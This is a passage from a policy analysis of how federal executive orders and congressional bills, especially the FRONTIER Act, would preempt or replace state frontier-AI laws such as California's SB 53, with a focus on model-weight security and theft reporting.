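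The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, received the narrower task of explaining when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. Requiring a company to describe how it protects its model weights does not alter any outputs.

Finally, the order asks two White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave alone lawful state rules on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, and the state government's own purchase and use of AI. Frontier security is not on this list of exceptions. A state might claim that a rule about locks and guards at data centers concerns infrastructure, but that argument would hardly cover a rule about which employees can copy a model. The list also includes "other topics as shall be determined," so the advisers could have added frontier security.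 The list limits only what the advisers may propose, and Congress can preempt or exempt whichever state laws it chooses.

### What the agencies did

The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, within the 30 days allowed. The other agencies missed their March 11 deadlines. On June 22, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote in WLF (2026), the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation, that Commerce had yet to publish either its list or the notice about broadband money. His account contradicts some websites' claim that the list appeared on March 11. So more than six months after the order, no official list named SB 53. The FCC's 90 days to act on a federal disclosure standard had not started either, because they begin only when the list comes out.

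Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* noted that the order names only Colorado's AI Act, but said that Commerce might add SB 53 and the RAISE Act to its list. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, urged the department to examine laws from their own states. They wrote that the RAISE Act's broad reach makes New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

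The task force's first success came in Colorado. The state's AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when AI helps make important decisions, such as hiring. xAI sued on April 9 to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later. That day, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it completely. The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one.

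The case shows that federal pressure can work quickly, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to SB 53. Colorado had agreed to stop enforcing its law before the court acted, so the outcome is weak evidence of how the constitutional arguments would fare against a state that defended its law. Colorado had also tried to control how companies design and use their systems. The law firm Akerman contrasts that approach with Illinois's SB 315, which it compares loosely to securities law because the act requires companies to publish information and leaves others to judge it.

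The FTC followed on July 1 with a proposed policy statement, almost four months late. In it, the FTC argues that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that Colorado had already repealed the version of its law that the statement attacks. Even supporters of preemption doubted that the proposal would work, according to *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026). The FTC's theory depends on a state changing what models produce, so it does not extend to the security of model weights.

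In August, the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give its views without joining the case.

There is no publicly reported federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 as of early December 2026.

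One likely reason is that the department has so far relied on a company to sue first. Jung expects it to face greater difficulties in cases it brings alone. A frontier developer could sue over SB 53, but Anthropic praised the law when Newsom signed it, and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen it. xAI is a more obvious candidate because it has already sued in Colorado and Minnesota, though complying with SB 53 takes it little effort if a barebones framework is enough. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so companies have had less reason to challenge it so far.

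Trump's order has not deterred states from passing AI laws. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following year. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were passing more AI rules six months after Trump's warning.

### Back to Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the recommendations that the order had called for. They cover preemption and other subjects, including children's safety, the effect of data centers on electricity bills, and copyright. The administration maintains that training a model on copyrighted works is legal. Under the recommendations, states would keep their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI.

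The White House's recommendations went further on frontier models than the order had. The order was directed at burdensome state laws, but the proposed ban on state regulation of AI development would apply however light the burden, so it would probably preempt even SB 53's security clause. The recommendations would also stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. A thief who uses a stolen model to attack a hospital is a third party, so a state might be unable to punish a developer whose carelessness made the theft possible. The White House proposed no federal duty to secure model weights in return.

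By contrast, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress in September to immediately create a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The November 2026 elections make a ban on state AI laws without federal rules to replace them less likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that AI will be at the top of the new Congress's agenda in January. Republicans could not pass the moratorium in 2025 even though they controlled both chambers, and Senate Democrats were united against it. Trump can veto any bill he considers too burdensome, so a law that overrides state AI laws would probably need federal rules that both he and the Democrats could accept.

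## What would federal bills put in place of the state rules on model weights?

The closest thing to a federal replacement today is voluntary. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which mostly directs agencies to defend government networks and use AI to find software flaws. It also declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". But no agency has to check how developers guard their weights, and the order puts no duties on developers.

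The order gave officials 60 days to design a framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber abilities before release. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's main electronic spy agency, uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the scheme does not authorize mandatory licensing.

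The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk. These would matter most if the government received the weights themselves, because that would create another copy that a spy could steal. The requirements apply only to what the developer shares, so the developer could leave the security of its own copies unchanged.

The 60 days ran out on August 1. By December, federal review seems to have become less voluntary than the order suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring federal approval before each release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could improve weight security if they examined it. However, the June order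 has no penalty for a company that refuses, and a president can drop an executive policy at any time.

### The Great American AI Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also have set federal rules for frontier developers. Its first title contained these rules and defined frontier AI frameworks, critical safety incidents and independent verification organizations, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*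 (2026).

The draft also proposed that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, audit the security of model weights. Congress could have learned from the audit how well the weights are protected, which the published frameworks do not show, but companies would not have had to fix the problems the auditors found.

Whether the draft would have displaced state rules on weight security depends on the word "development". Securing a finished model isn't development in the ordinary sense, but Bullock expects courts to read the bar broadly, and there are good reasons to think they would. Laboratories keep training and testing a model long after they complete its first version, and SB 53's clause protects unreleased weights, many of which belong to unfinished models. The clause is also part of a framework that mostly concerns how a company tests its models and decides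 whether to use them. A judge who found that the framework requirement regulates development might strike down the whole requirement, including the clause on weights.

The next bill that Obernolte and Trahan wrote could support either side. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "storage" separately from its "development", which suggests that the two differ. But the bill also counts spending on security as an "AI-related development expenditure". Under the June draft, a state that wanted to enforce a weight-security rule would have had to litigate whether security is part of development, possibly for much of the three years.

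### Federal duties under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part of their draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party. The bill drops the draft's audit of weight security by the Government Accountability Office, which would instead report each year on the market for private safety assessors.

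Section 4 would require large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework covering, among other subjects, "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". California's SB 53 has a similar clause, but its term "unreleased" is ambiguous, whereas "nonpublic" plainly covers the weights of a model that customers can use but not download.

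The bill also defines a large developer differently than California does. The company and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, whereas California's test is $500 million in revenue in one year. The federal test would therefore cover some start-ups that have spent billions but have few customers, though not those with almost no sales.

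Under SB 53, a company can promise as little as it likes in its framework, but the FRONTIER Act might set a minimum. Section 3 would give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to issue regulations with minimum requirements for frameworks. The regulations must address every subject in section 4, including the cybersecurity of weights, and the official must review them at least once a year. If they required every framework to include a commitment to encrypt weights and let no employee copy them alone, that would amount to a binding national standard for securing weights, because developers must comply with their own frameworks.

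The Under Secretary could also ask for much less, such as a paragraph on whether the company uses encryption. The bill also has a drafting flaw. Section 4 lists what a framework must contain but doesn't mention the section 3 regulations. The fines are for violations of section 4. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", and a court would probably read the two sections together. Still, a company fined for weak security could argue that its framework met every requirement in section 4. Adding one sentence to the bill would remove that defense.

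Each large developer would need a yearly independent audit of whether it follows its framework. The developer could require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy or remove material, which limits the risk of leaks from the audit. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also have to hire an organization licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their precautions are adequate. This is a harder test than compliance because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a theft.

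Each violation of section 4 would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation. A developer that concealed a theft for 30 days past the deadline could therefore owe up to $30 million. The fines would apply to all frontier developers, including small ones, which SB 53's penalty clause excludes.

State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could sue for the same penalties or for a court order to comply. The US attorney general could join such a case, or file a separate one over the same violations, which would put the state's case on hold. A lenient federal settlement might end a stronger state case. California would lose much of its power to write the rules but could help enforce the federal ones, unless the Justice Department filed its own case.

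The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could make the restriction depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", so a company might have to secure its weights before it could use the model again. No federal official could restrict a model because of such a risk in any other way, which would rule out another improvised order on that ground like the one against Fable 5. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. These powers would not help much after a theft, because an order binds the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, and a foreign spy agency would ignore the order.

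### What states would lose

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: public or private disclosure, outside audits, and incident reporting. Incident reporting expressly includes "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights". A state could not require a company to describe its weight security, hire an auditor to check it, or report a theft, at least if those obligations were new. It also could not make a company hand over weights for an audit, and that limit is a real gain for security.

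The list does not include security controls. If California required developers to keep frontier weights on machines with no internet connection, the rule might survive preemption on the wording alone, because it would not make companies disclose, audit or report anything. Yet it would burden a company far more than the description SB 53 requires. No court has interpreted the clause, and the sponsors may not have intended this result.

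A developer would have two decent counterarguments. First, federal law can displace a state law that obstructs its purpose, even if no clause expressly covers that law, and the developer could argue that Congress wanted the Under Secretary to decide which controls are necessary. Second, the bill preserves state laws on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers in "model development, training, evaluation, or release", which suggests that Congress meant to keep states from regulating how developers build and release models. But that condition limits an exception and does not create a separate ban. Because the federal requirements are a "minimum", a state could also argue that it was only adding to them. I think a narrow state rule would have a reasonable chance of surviving, though the state would struggle to enforce it without reports or audits.

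The word "new" leaves it unclear whether existing state laws would survive. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive if it means obligations created after the bill passes, but much of all three could be preempted if it means obligations beyond those in federal law. The ban covers "enforcing" laws as well as "adopting" them, which fits the broader reading better, but "enforcing" could also refer to laws that states pass later in defiance of the ban. Trahan's office describes the clause in its summary as "aimed at" the three state laws. Judges may take the summary into account, but Congress would not be voting on it.

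The ambiguity is more serious because the federal duties would not start at once. Frameworks would not be due until a year after the bill became law, and the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Section 9 has no such delay, so if it displaced the state laws at once, developers could spend months with no duty to publish a framework or report a theft to anyone. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill on an online forum, warns that the federal rules might not survive review, and calls displacing the state laws under those conditions "a bold bet". The bill has no clause that would restore state duties if a court struck down the federal ones.

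The bill also leaves out the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. Anyone could report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not stop an employer from firing an employee who did so. This matters for weight security because employees are often the first to see that too many people can copy a file. California's protections might survive, because protecting employees is not one of the three areas in section 9.

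Consumer and safety groups disagreed about the bill. Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology policy, had objected to the June draft but supported the July bill because its preemption was narrower, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, continued to object to the preemption and to the lack of whistleblower protections.

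### A theft that hurts nobody

The table compares what a developer must report under SB 53, under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and under a moratorium that blocked state laws without replacing them. It uses the earlier example of a foreign intelligence service that secretly copies a model's weights. The developer finds convincing evidence of the theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and nobody has been harmed.

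| Rules in force | Nobody has come to harm | The stolen model later injures someone |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Report to the Under Secretary of Commerce by 9 a.m. on Thursday | The report on the theft is already due |
| Moratorium | No report | No report |

The FRONTIER Act also keeps SB 53's 24-hour reporting rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the moratorium, other laws, such as securities law, could still require a listed company to tell its investors about a theft that affected its finances.

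The FRONTIER Act does much better than SB 53 here because it treats the theft of model weights as an incident in itself. Federal investigators would learn of a theft while they might still be able to trace the thief or warn other laboratories, and attorneys general who had opted in would also receive the report. But the 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a theft has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring might never have to report anything. Customers and the public might not learn of the theft, though Congress would get yearly anonymized figures from 2028.

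### The November drafts

The July bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One of its Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted the committee to take it up that month and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

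Overriding state law was still part of the negotiations then. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws. The duty of care might have covered a developer that was careless with its weights.

After the elections, the leading proposals no longer sought to override stronger state rules. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill does not preempt stronger state laws. That would remove most of the problems with section 9, including the gap before the federal duties begin. The change has also lost the bill some support, at least for now, since Obernolte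 has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills and say that it contains no binding federal safety standards.

Three other members, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors published a full discussion draft on December 2.

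The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use, and would require models to meet government safety standards. A standard for how a model behaves doesn't protect its weights, so the benefit for weight security depends on whether officials also set standards for the companies' own systems. The evaluators would be additional insiders, some perhaps with access to very sensitive systems, and the companies would have to guard against theft by them too. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The delay would harm weight security less than under the July FRONTIER Act, because the state laws would remain in force in the meantime.

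The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. It would not preempt stronger state laws either.

All three bills conflict with the White House's March recommendations, because each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let states go further. Companies that want one national rulebook also have reason to object, since a federal floor would add federal rules without removing any state rules. For weight security alone, the extra paperwork would be modest as long as the state rules remain this similar.

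Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then chair the committees and decide which bills get hearings and votes. That helps proposals for a federal floor and makes a bill like the July version, which could displace SB 53, much harder to pass without concessions. But Democrats can't enact a floor alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. So far, Maloy is the only Republican who formally backs any of the three bills.
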